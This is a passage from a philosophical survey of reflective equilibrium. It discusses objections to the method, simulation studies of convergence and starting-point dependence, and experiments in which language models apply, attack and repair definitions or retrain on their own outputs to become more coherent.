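That reply relies on a method close to Goodman's own. Stich and Nisbett test a definition of "justified" against judgments about cases and revise it when the two conflict. They first propose that a rule is justified if it is in equilibrium for the experts in a society. This deals with the gamblers, but it implies that a person who says "The experts reject this rule, but it is justified" contradicts himself, when he may only be unwise. They therefore settle on the view that to call a rule justified is to say that it agrees with the reflective practice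 of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate.

The revised definition makes the choice of people part of the starting point. Stich and Nisbett accept that some disputes about justification will then have no rational resolution, and they compare these to political disputes. Stich later argued, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, that the most serious objection to reflective equilibrium also applies to what he calls analytic epistemology, a tradition that tries to choose between ways of reasoning by analysing concepts such as justification. If he is right, his 1980 analysis with Nisbett has the same problem as Goodman's.

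### The charge of conservatism

A separate objection concerns how little the process might change:

1. The process requires a person to revise her commitments only where they conflict.
2. Prejudices can be consistent with one another.
3. Therefore, a person with consistent prejudices can keep them all.

Brandt made the point in 1985, writing that the method seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Premise 1 is roughly true of narrow reflective equilibrium but false of the wide version, since a consistent set of prejudices may still conflict with biology or economics. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from the narrow version to the wide one to forestall this complaint, though he doubts that reflective equilibrium can do what its defenders expect.

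Theoretical virtues also make premise 1 false, since they can be a reason to revise consistent commitments. But these revisions may not be improvements. Suppose a landlord believes that people from a certain region make bad tenants, except for three families he knows. He could simplify his view by giving up either the generalisation or the exceptions. If he gives up the exceptions, his theory is simple and covers every case, but he is more prejudiced than before. The main reason not to do this is his experience of the three families, and that reason comes from independent credibility, not simplicity.

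The reply to Brandt's earlier objection may even strengthen the charge of conservatism. Prescott-Couch, in *Nietzschean Genealogy and Philosophical Methodology*, points out that if initial commitments have some credibility of their own, a person loses something each time she gives one up. These losses add up, so she cannot avoid them by reaching a radically new position through small revisions. He cites Jeff McMahan, who holds that we cannot give up some moral beliefs merely to make our views more coherent. Prescott-Couch concludes that any argument for a radical change will be less plausible than the common-sense beliefs it overturns.

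The tension is real, but the conclusion seems too strong. Beisbart and Brun do not assume that every initial commitment is credible. If a person learns that a belief came from an unreliable source, she loses little by dropping it, and she may find that many of her beliefs came from the same source. The process then tends to preserve only commitments that deserve some protection, provided that her theories about reliable sources are sound.

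### Other methods also start somewhere

Defenders often point out that their critics have starting points too. Singer, who distrusts judgments about particular cases, calls some basic moral principles "rational intuitions". The argument about random killing persuades only readers who already think random killing is wrong. Stich and Nisbett took it as obvious that the gambler's rule is invalid. Beisbart and Brun add that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification must assume that people can tell, to some extent, which claims deserve belief.

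This is a fair reply to a critic who objects to any reliance on unproved convictions. But it doesn't show that a particular person's convictions are good, and some rival methods start from something else. Brandt proposed a method he called cognitive psychotherapy, which asks what a person would want after repeatedly confronting her desires with the relevant facts. Her desires may also be the product of a bad upbringing, but the method doesn't start from the moral convictions that Brandt distrusted.

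### Commitments that do not belong together

All these objections concern commitments that may be false or unsupported. Prescott-Couch raises a different worry, that commitments on one topic may be too varied to unify. He takes the idea from Friedrich Nietzsche, who argued that punishment has served so many purposes over its history that nobody can define it.

Prescott-Couch compares this to reading a confusing document and then learning that a friend made it by pasting together two essays by different authors on different subjects. A reader who knows this should stop looking for a single argument. He thinks the same may be true of some moral and political commitments:

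1. People's commitments on some topics come from several independent sources, such as pagan, Christian and free-market thought, and nothing has coordinated these sources.
2. Therefore, no account of such a topic is likely to be unified and also preserve most of the commitments.
3. Reflective equilibrium requires an account that does both.
4. Therefore, people are unlikely to reach reflective equilibrium on such topics.

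The step to 2 works only if there is no coordination. If two students each solve half of a mathematics problem correctly, their answers will fit together because both students are responding to the same mathematics. The answers of two students with the same bad teacher may also fit together. The argument is therefore most convincing for subjects with no independent facts to respond to. A moral realist, who thinks that there are moral facts, can reply that pagans and Christians were both partly right about them.

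Premise 3 is also open to dispute. Baumberger and Brun ask a person to explain her revisions but don't require her to keep most of her commitments. Prescott-Couch answers that in practice people mostly do keep them, because they begin with what is familiar and revise as little as possible. If he is right, the argument applies to most actual uses of reflective equilibrium, even if not to the ideal version.

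If commitments are fragmented, making them coherent can also do harm. Philosophers who look for unity in existing institutions may end up defending them. Prescott-Couch also discusses Edward Said's complaint that Western scholars turned "the Orient" into a single, easily understood thing, losing sight of the people who lived there. A neat definition of a political term can similarly hide a conflict that its users ought to notice.

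Explication is less exposed to this argument than a search for the one correct definition. Prescott-Couch exempts definitions that are based on a function or a natural kind and set many intuitions aside. Gold, for example, can be defined even though it has had many social meanings. Where the commitments are fragmented, it may be right to introduce several explicata, as Bar-Hillel and Carnap did for "amount of information". The history of a concept would then help to clarify the explicandum.

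### Does a stipulated definition need a good starting point?

An explicatum is stipulated, so bad initial commitments cannot make its definition false. Suppose a gambler defines a roulette number as "due" if it has not come up in the last hundred spins. His definition is clear, and his mistaken beliefs about roulette do not affect what it means. Other people can test whether the concept is useful by recording many spins of a fair wheel and counting how often due numbers win. They will find that due numbers win about as often as any others, so the concept is useless for predicting the next spin. People with different opinions about luck can all run this test, as long as they agree that the concept's purpose is prediction. To this extent the objection is weaker against definitions than against moral beliefs.

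Whether a person accepts a definition's purpose may depend on where they start. Haslanger's definition of "woman" is meant for theories that aim to fight injustice against women. Someone who starts out believing there is no such injustice will see no need for the definition, and showing them that it serves its purpose well will not change their mind.

The weight a method gives to principles and to judgments about cases raises a similar problem. McPherson observes in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that a method that favours plausible general principles over judgments about cases would make it much easier to defend standard forms of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. A definition of "right action" could therefore win because of how its author decided to weigh principles against cases before considering any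 rival definitions.

Beisbart and Brun reasonably reply that people with different goals, weights or background theories are bound to disagree, but this does not help someone who suspects that her own goals are bad or her background theories false.

Background theories matter even in the roulette test. The gambler could look at the same record and say that the due numbers are now more overdue than ever. Concluding from past spins that due numbers will do no better in future requires reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The test works for "due" because nearly everyone accepts this kind of reasoning. It cannot work in the same way for Goodman's own concept, valid inductive inference, because anyone who judges a definition of that concept by its record of successful predictions has already assumed that some inductive inferences are valid.

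## How much does the starting point decide in simulations?

The examples of the fanatic and the gambler show that a careful process can end badly, but not how often. Researchers can count how often this happens in computer models, because a program can run the same process from thousands of starting points. The counts are relevant to three questions that are easy to confuse.

Starting-point dependence is how much the outcome changes when a person's initial commitments change and everything else stays the same. Path dependence is how much the outcome changes when her initial commitments stay the same but she considers cases in a different order or breaks a tie differently. Convergence is when people who start with different commitments end up closer together. People could converge and still reach different definitions because their initial commitments differed. Two people who start with identical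 commitments can also reach different results, as happened with the tie in the seven-sentence example.

### Two agents on an artificial topic

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran Beisbart and colleagues' model on 13,000 artificial topics. Each topic has seven sentences, their negations, and five to eight randomly generated arguments. The sentences have no content, so a topic is only a pattern of which sentences imply which. For each topic, the program drew two random sets of at least three initial commitments, one for each of two agents who never interact. The model weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

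Freivogel counts only full equilibrium states, in which theory and commitments match exactly. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 (52%) led to at least one such state. He leaves out other results because critics cannot fairly blame reflective equilibrium for the defects of a result that falls short of it. Leaving them out is reasonable in a defence of the ideal, but it means the figures on agreement cover only about half of the starting points.

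This model has no order of cases, so two runs from the same starting point can differ only through random tie-breaking. Of the 13,621 starting points, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one full equilibrium state, and the other 23% led to two or more.

Differences between starting points had a larger effect. In 2,444 topics, each of the two agents had exactly one full equilibrium state, but the two agents had the same state in only 648 of these topics (27%). Ties cannot explain the disagreement in the other 73%, because each agent had only one such state. The topic and the weights were the same for both agents, and only their initial commitments differed.

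These starting points were random and mostly far apart, so the result does not show what a small change would do. The nearest evidence is that pairs of agents with more similar initial commitments tended to reach more similar results. But this is an average trend, so one commitment could still decide between rival definitions in some cases, as s6 and ¬s6 did in the seven-sentence example. A direct test would change one view at a time. It would take little computation, since an agent can change her view of each of the seven sentences in two ways, which gives only 14 variations on each starting point.

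### Do the agents end up closer together?

Freivogel measures agreement in two ways. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction, given the arguments. Their similarity, a number between 0 and 1, is 1 minus the distance between the agents divided by 14, the greatest possible distance. Each sentence adds 2 to the distance if one agent accepts it and the other rejects it, and 1 if only one of them has a view. If two agents contradict each other on one sentence and only one of them has a view on each of two others, their similarity is 1 − 4/14, or 0.71.

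Agreement increased on both measures. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, the share that were compatible rose from 7% to 31%, and mean similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

The first increase probably overstates the convergence. An agent may start with commitments that contradict one another, given the arguments, and such a set counts as incompatible with every other set. She must remove the contradiction to reach full equilibrium, which can make her compatible with the other agent even if their views are otherwise no closer. Similarity avoids this problem because it compares the agents' views sentence by sentence and ignores the arguments.

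The process also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. This happens when only a very unsystematic theory could account for both agents' commitments together. Each agent then prefers a simpler theory, and the two simpler theories contradict each other.

### Every possible starting point

Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel simulated the process on 30 artificial topics, starting in each from all 2,186 possible non-empty sets of initial commitments. In the median topic, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium state, but they reached only 22 different states.

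This answers critics who expect as many outcomes as starting points. But there are fewer outcomes partly because of how full equilibrium is defined. The commitments must be exactly the content of some theory, and fewer sets of sentences meet this condition than can serve as initial commitments.

The results for single sentences are less reassuring, because in all 30 topics every sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium state and rejected in another. Someone who wanted to defend a particular claim could always have found a starting point that led to it. Ties can make one starting point lead to several states, but of the 30,879 starting points that reached full equilibrium, only 8 led to a group of states that between them accepted and rejected every sentence. So in this model, the range of possible conclusions comes almost entirely from the range of starting points.

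Freivogel does not consider this a serious problem, because people who discover that they disagree have a reason to reconsider and may revise their views further. But the agents in the model never learn of each other's views, so the simulations give no evidence that reconsidering would lead to agreement.

### How much depends on the weights?

Freivogel repeated both experiments with other weights. The table lists the weights in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The second column covers pairs in which each agent had exactly one full equilibrium state, and the last column is based on the runs from every possible starting point.

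| Weights | Same state for both agents | Compatible pairs, start and end | Mean similarity, start and end | Different states per topic (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

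The figures for the start vary between rows, presumably because the weights affect which pairs reach full equilibrium and so enter the count.

Freivogel concludes that the findings are robust. The direction of change is the same in every row, but its size varies. When faithfulness has a weight of 0.25 or more, mean similarity rises by only 0.01. The agents agree most often when systematicity has the largest weight. Freivogel suggests that this is because requiring systematic theories leaves fewer candidates, and so fewer ways to disagree.

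He also chose his main weights because they often lead to full equilibrium. Other weights can lead there much less often. Freivogel (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Virtuously Circular*, reran the seven-sentence example from 500 random starting points. With Beisbart and colleagues' published weights, 93% of the runs ended at a global optimum, and 75% of those were full equilibrium states. With the weights of account and faithfulness swapped, 98% of the runs ended at a global optimum, but only 5% of those were full equilibrium states.

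A high score therefore doesn't show that a state is coherent. With the weights swapped, the agent in the earlier worked example can get its highest score by keeping both s6 and the principle s1, which contradict each other. That state scores 0.9918, the same as the coherent state under the published weights.

### How much depends on the rules of the search?

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares four variants of the model. The original squares the penalties and has the agent compare all the alternatives at each revision. The other three make the penalties linear, have the agent consider only alternatives that differ from her present position in one sentence (which is more realistic), or do both. The simulations cover 200 random topics of six to nine sentences, with 20 starting points for each topic and 36 sets of weights.

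The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports how often the final states of the process were global optima, and how many of the global optima the process could reach from the given starting point:

| Penalties | Alternatives considered | Final states that are global optima | Global optima reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | all | 76% | 49% |
| Linear | all | 73% | 33% |
| Linear | one change | 45% | 14% |
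| Squared | one change | 33% | 27% |

An agent who changes one view at a time often stops before she reaches the best state. The share of such agents' final states that were global optima also fell as topics grew from six to nine sentences. This matters because *Global Optima and Fixed Points* recommends this kind of search for topics too large for the original model. The last column shows a different kind of path dependence. In all four variants, more than half of the global optima could not be reached from the given starting point, so an agent may end with one definition although another would have scored just as well.

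According to the chapter *Consistency*, only 74% to 77% of global optima had consistent commitments, depending on the variant.

Changing the weights has a gradual effect with squared penalties but an abrupt one with linear penalties. The appendix *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* describes the abrupt effect in two theorems. If account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium state. If faithfulness has more weight than account, every global optimum has maximum faithfulness, so the agent gives up none of her initial commitments. A tiny change in the weights near this boundary can therefore determine whether she may revise her starting point at all.

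Linear penalties also have a drawback. In the variants where agents compare all alternatives, about 8% of global optima under linear penalties were trivial, meaning that a single sentence was both the whole theory and the only commitment. Under squared penalties, the share was 1% (appendix *Trivial Endpoints*). Freivogel and Cacean decline to name a best variant because performance depends so much on the weights and the size of the topic.

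### Ten agents who take one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model that is closer to how philosophers use thought experiments. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. For example, the cases might be versions of a story about whether Emma knows she has a diamond in her pocket, and in some versions a thief has tried to steal it. A principle, or "rule", consists of a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule.

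For example, the rule with centre YYYN and tolerance 0.25 covers YYYN and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. Suppose an agent with this rule comes to NYYY and has the intuition that she should accept it. The rule excludes NYYY because it differs from the centre in two features. She can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, raise the tolerance or move the centre.

If she moves the centre, NYYN and YYYY are equally good choices, since each is one feature away from both the old centre and the new case. Her choice affects how she judges cases about which she has no intuition. She will accept NNYN and reject YYNY if she chooses NYYN, and do the opposite if she chooses YYYY.

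The order of cases also matters, because agents in this model never reverse a verdict. Suppose the agent has no intuition about YYNN and considers it before NYYY. Her rule covers YYNN, so she accepts it. She can then no longer accept NYYY just by moving the centre, because the two cases differ in three features and no centre is within one feature of both. If she had considered NYYY first and moved the centre, she would have rejected YYNN.

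Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran this process with ten agents who did not interact, and counted how many different equilibria they reached. The program guarantees that each agent reaches one. When the agents started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. When they all started with the same rule, they reached fewer but still diverged. They diverged more if they had intuitions about more cases, since each conflict between an intuition and a rule gives agents another chance to choose differently.

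Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance had fewer options than agents who mostly moved the centre, so they agreed more often. But some of them reduced their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases, and a group that agreed on such a rule would have converged on a useless concept.

The number of equilibria stayed low only when the agents shared a starting rule, the number of intuitions, the order of cases, the habits for resolving conflicts and a ranking of features by importance. Even then, agents could reach different equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried patterned intuitions, where agents had an intuition to accept a case only if it had a particular feature. This helped keep the number of equilibria low when agents had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases, and made no clear difference otherwise.

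Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour success, so real people should find agreement at least as hard. Their argument is more convincing for individual equilibrium than for agreement between people. The ban on reversing verdicts ensures that every agent finishes, but it makes her early choices permanent. People who can revise old verdicts might undo the effects of an unlucky order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that rules that guarantee each agent an equilibrium make a shared one harder to reach.

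### Do the two models contradict each other?

Freivogel concludes that the process promotes agreement, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that a shared equilibrium is surprisingly hard to reach. Much of the difference comes from how strictly they define agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count two agents as having reached different equilibria if they classify even one case differently. Most of Freivogel's agents also fail to agree by an equally strict standard. His more favourable conclusion rests on partial agreement, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter do not measure.

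The agents also choose theories differently. Freivogel's agents prefer systematic theories, and they agree most when this preference is strong. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents have no such preference and change their rules as little as they can. Theoretical virtues may therefore do more than mutual adjustment itself to bring agents into agreement. Testing this would require adding a preference for systematic rules to the second model. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the two models, since they represent different versions of the method.

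### From artificial topics to real definitions

In some simulated runs, identical agents reach different equilibria, which proves that following the rules correctly does not guarantee one result. Even one such case would be enough to prove this. The simulations don't establish how often it happens in general, because the percentages depend on how the researchers generated their topics and starting points.

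People who argue about the definition of democracy do not start with random commitments. If they meet Brun's condition for a shared subject, they already agree about most ordinary cases, and Freivogel's results suggest that they would then end up with fairly similar positions. But they may still disagree about the commitments that decide between rival definitions, for example about whether ancient Athens was a democracy, and simulations on random topics cannot show how common this is.

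Real topics are also much larger. Freivogel mentions Tanja Rechnitzer's defense of a precautionary principle, which uses reflective equilibrium and involves more than a hundred elements. A hundred sentences allow 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many to compare. He expects larger topics to produce more ties and therefore more outcomes. Exact ties arise partly because the model counts all commitments equally. They would probably be rarer if some commitments counted for more than others, though people would still face close decisions. Neither model includes independent credibility or lets agents discuss their results, and either addition could change the figures.

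Content matters too, as Freivogel's small example about killing and saving shows. The agent starts with two common verdicts about the trolley, that one may divert it and that one may not push someone in front of it. She also holds that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages. The only general principle available is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. The agent adopts it and gives up her verdict about diverting the trolley. A principle that allowed people to redirect an existing threat but not to create a new one might have fitted all three verdicts, but she could not consider it because the example included only those verdicts and the one principle.

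## Can language models carry out the adjustments?

The agents in these simulations could adopt only the sentences and principles that a programmer had supplied. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can write new definitions and describe new cases, so they could do some of the work that the formal models leave to the programmer. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this work separately, for example by having a language model apply a definition to cases, or find cases that conflict with a definition and then repair the definition.

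A language model may not have commitments. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) concluded that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. They proposed a way to read the strength of a model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For judging definitions, a modest sense of "commitment" is enough, in which a model accepts a claim if it gives the same verdict whenever someone asks. If a model's verdicts change with the phrasing of the question, it has no definite commitment for a definition to agree with.

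### Applying a definition to cases

In 1955 Carnap imagined an investigator who gives a robot a definition and a description of some individual, then asks whether the individual falls under the concept. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, did this with a language model, using the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" and Haslanger's definition of "woman". He first gave the model the definition and a description of an individual, and asked for an argument that used only the information in the definition. In a second prompt he added the argument and asked for a one-word answer, "positive" or "negative", with "negative" in case of doubt.

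Allen compared the answers with Wikidata, a public database that records which things belong to which classes. He reports that the method can classify well, and that the model's arguments helped locate faults in the definitions or the data. For example, the astronomers' definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so a model that applies it correctly would exclude the planets of other stars, even if a database lists them as planets. Someone then has to decide whether to change the definition or the database. In a follow-up, Allen (2024) recommends that people who design concepts use this comparison to see how a proposed definition departs from recorded facts.

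The first prompt is flawed because it has the model argue only for including the individual, and the final answer may simply follow that argument. Requesting arguments both for and against would show how much the answer depends on which one the model has just written.

### The Counterexample Game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested the next two steps, finding conflicts and repairing the definition. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and ten verbs such as "to lie". One instance of a model proposed a counterexample to the definition, and another revised the definition to deal with it. The next round started from the revised definition. The second instance was instructed not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

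In one set of chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, giving 6,000 cycles of attack and repair. In the other set, Claude Opus 4.5 did every step for ten rounds, giving 1,200 cycles. In half of the chains the models saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, and in the other half they saw only the current definition.

A counterexample is valid if the definition misclassifies the case, either by including something that isn't an instance of the concept or by excluding something that is. Opus 4.5 judged 3,000 of the counterexamples. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy also judged 60 of them, all from early rounds of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from.

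The five people accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60%. A human rater and Opus disagreed in 108 of the 300 judgments, and Opus accepted the counterexample in 96 of these. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the validity rates that Opus produced as upper bounds. Opus also wrote these counterexamples, so its approval is not an independent check on them.

The human experts did not agree closely with one another either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of experts and from 0.23 to 0.46 between each expert and Opus. Individual experts thus agreed with Opus about as well as with each other, but Opus accepted counterexamples much more often.

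The chain for "game", for example, began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun". The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five people and Opus accepted it, since poker is still a game. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this is not a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample, appealing to psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Under the procedure's rules, the next repair then had to count this kind of play as a game.

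### Longer definitions

Over the 50 rounds of the mixed chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings, on a five-point scale, rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%.

The number of valid counterexamples probably fell because the prompt requested a counterexample in every round, and the models produced unsound ones once they ran out of sound ones. If it had fallen because the definitions were getting better and so harder to attack, the accuracy ratings should have continued to rise. By the last round, about nine in ten repairs addressed a problem that did not exist, even by Opus's lenient count. One could test this explanation by allowing a model to answer that it has found no counterexample, and ending the chain there.

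Over ten rounds, 36% of the counterexamples from Opus alone were valid, compared with 21% from the mixed group. Opus's first counterexample to a definition was valid in 69% of chains, but the rate fell to between 17% and 30% in the second half of the chain. Its share of valid counterexamples was almost the same with access to the earlier rounds (35%) as without it (36%).

Drucker and Mahowald also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break the definitions into component conditions and track which conditions each version contained. Nearly every chain for "to forgive" kept the condition that the person gives up resentment. But in the chains for "expert", the condition that an expert must understand principles, not just have knowledge, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. Beisbart and colleagues' formal model cannot cycle like this, because every change has to raise a score. The Counterexample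 Game has no score, so a repair can bring back a condition that an earlier repair removed.

The evidence that the definitions stopped improving is weaker than the evidence about counterexamples. No human rated the definitions, and a five-point scale may miss small gains. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have improved their analyses of concepts such as causation over long periods, but they did not have people play the same game, so people might also stop improving after two rounds. Stronger models have come out since the experiment and may do better.

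### Verdicts that cannot be withdrawn

The game lacks an essential part of reflective equilibrium, because only the definition can change. If the models had played it with "fish" when everyone still counted whales as fish, whales would have been a valid counterexample to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", and the repaired definition would have had to include whales. The models could not have withdrawn the judgment that whales are fish, as the biologists did.

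This is reasonable for the task Drucker and Mahowald set, conceptual analysis, which means stating conditions that fit a concept as people already use it. A valid counterexample refutes an analysis, but in an explication it only forces a choice between keeping the definition and keeping the judgment. The models never had to make that choice, and they could not have made it well, because nobody told them what the definitions were for. Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge that they presented the concepts out of context, and that some readers will doubt that such concepts have a single accurate analysis.

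Theoretical virtues such as conciseness played almost no part in the repairs. Opus rated conciseness afterwards, but no rating affected the next round. The ban on merely listing exceptions did favour systematic definitions, but the repairing models often added lists of exceptions anyway.

An experiment closer to reflective equilibrium would give the repairing model a purpose and a list of accepted verdicts, and let it withdraw a verdict if it gave a reason. The results so far don't show whether models would use this option well. They might withdraw too many verdicts, since the easiest way to save a definition is to drop every verdict that conflicts with it.

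### Models that train on their own conclusions

In older experiments, a model's judgments could change, but there were no definitions to adjust. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, began by observing that language models contradict themselves. One model, for example, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Betz and Richardson suspected that such contradictions can arise even if every text the model learned from is consistent.

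Three authors are enough to show how. Suppose they rank three tennis players by height, from tallest to shortest:

- The first author's ranking is Ann, Beth, Cleo.
- The second author's ranking is Beth, Cleo, Ann.
- The third author's ranking is Cleo, Ann, Beth.

Two of the three authors hold that Ann is taller than Beth, two that Beth is taller than Cleo, and two that Cleo is taller than Ann. Each author is consistent, but the majority views form a circle. If a model's degree of belief in each sentence matched the share of authors who accept it, all three sentences would get 2/3. Betz and Richardson measure the violation by adding the two lowest of the three degrees of belief and subtracting 1, which here gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. A result of 0 or less would mean no violation.

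To test this, they invented a language in which every sentence compares two of 200 items. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each author with a consistent ranking of some of the items, and trained a new T5 language model on each group's texts. They then hid the comparing word in a sentence and took the probability the model assigned to each possible word as its degree of belief. Where more than two thirds of the authors had expressed a view, the model's degree of belief typically differed from the share of authors who held that belief by about 0.10 to 0.15. Some models violated up to one in five of the constraints tested.

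Each model then went through 600 steps of training on its own output. At each step, it received sentences that it already gave a high probability and continued them into short texts. A program selected sentences from the texts the model had scored highest and trained the model on them. Because the original texts contained arguments, the new ones did too. A text that began with "Ann is taller than Beth" and "Beth is taller than Cleo" could continue with "Ann is taller than Cleo" even if the model had given that sentence a low probability, and training on the sentence raised its probability.

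In one set of groups, the share of violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain depended on the self-generated texts. The changes shrank over time, and the models' beliefs appeared to settle.

This process meets only what Betz and Richardson call a thin conception of reflective equilibrium. The invented language cannot express a general rule, so there are no principles to revise. There was also no fact about who was really taller. With the three tennis players, a model can restore consistency by giving up any one of the majority views. Each choice leaves a different ranking, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. Betz and Richardson leave open whether the method would work for models trained on natural language. Their sequel, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*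 (2023), also used artificial texts. In it, they argue that suitably trained models can hold degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and revise them in response to new evidence.

Later researchers have used the same idea with ordinary language models to make answers more accurate without telling the model which answers are right. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that several such methods, including debate between models, search exactly or approximately for the most coherent set of answers. They relate this search to reflective equilibrium and define coherence as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all the answers together.

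Suppose a model has to answer whether whales are fish and whether dolphins are fish. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for whales. Whichever answer it gives for whales, it gives the same answer for dolphins a probability of 0.9. Each pair of matching answers then has a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and a coherence of log₂ 0.45 ≈ −1.15. Calling whales fish and dolphins not fish has a joint probability of 0.05 and a coherence of about −4.32. The search answers one question at a time again, given all the other current answers, so it tends to remove mixed answers. Counting both animals as fish is exactly as coherent as counting neither, so the search doesn't favor either pair. It would favor one only if the model's initial probabilities were unequal, for example if "yes" for whales had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

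Qiu and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that the guidance that seems to be missing is already in the probabilities the model learned from its training text. Their main theorem shows that the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the true answers has the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. This resembles the condition of independent credibility, since coherence helps if the starting point was already informative. Like Dellsén's account, the theorem applies better to claims that can be true or false than to stipulated definitions. Their experiments are preliminary, and they did not compare their method directly with other ways of penalising complicated sets of answers.

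### How stable are the verdicts?

All of these methods require a model's verdicts to reflect more than the wording of a prompt. Direct evidence on whether they do is limited and comes mostly from older models. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, estimated how people and models organise concepts. The human results were much the same across cultures, languages and methods of measurement. A language model's results resembled the human ones fairly well in each task but varied much more between tasks. Betz and Richardson also mention several earlier findings that a model's answers depend heavily on the surrounding text, which can mislead it.

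The Counterexample Game adds some indirect, mixed evidence on newer models. The conditions for "expert" kept changing, which suggests that the model had no stable criterion for whether experts must understand principles. But the model's performance was not simply erratic. The share of valid counterexamples for a given concept was similar in all six Opus chains, averaging 55% for "neighbour" and 12% for "mistake".

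A direct test would present the same cases in several wordings and orders, and then again after a user had objected. Some objections would have to give a good argument and others only say "I disagree", because reflective equilibrium requires a model to change its verdict in response to the first kind but not the second. If the test counted all changed verdicts together, a model that never changed its verdict would look better than one that changed it only in response to good arguments. The test should include people as well, since the order and wording of cases also affected the professional philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied.

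### Where the initial commitments come from

The largest source of a model's initial commitments is the text it learned from. In Betz and Richardson's experiments, degrees of belief followed the number of authors who held a view rather than the quality of their reasons. The match was close only for sentences on which most authors had expressed a view. For sentences that few authors had discussed, the typical difference was between 0.23 and 0.40. If the same holds for ordinary language models, their verdicts will be least representative of what people think on unusual cases, which often decide between rival definitions.

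Training text also contains prejudices. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024), in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, propose using language models to expose bias in the typical examples people associate with a concept. A model whose verdicts reflect the prejudices in its training text is well suited to this, but those prejudices are also a reason not to treat its verdicts as considered judgments.

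After a model's initial training, developers fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. In constitutional AI, a model produces the ratings by applying a written list of principles. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares the raw training text to initial judgments and the fine-tuning data, which people have filtered, to considered judgments. The comparison is useful, but the filters differ. Rawls wanted to remove judgments that people make in haste or out of self-interest. Developers, as Brophy notes, select mainly for safe behaviour that complies with their norms, and sometimes to avoid a scandal, so a commitment may survive fine-tuning because it is inoffensive.

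Brophy also objects that constitutional AI revises the model's answers to fit the principles but doesn't revise the principles in light of the answers, which leaves any real reflection to the designers. His own scheme lists the written principles both as moral principles and as background theories, so their role is unclear. The difference matters because a background theory needs support of its own, while a written principle may be just an instruction from the developer.

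The remaining sources are the instructions a company attaches to every conversation, and the prompt itself. All twelve chains for "friend" in the Counterexample Game began with Drucker's definition, "A person you like who also likes you", which defines friendship as mutual liking. A chain that began with a definition based on loyalty or shared history might have ended with a different one.

### Many runs are not many starting points

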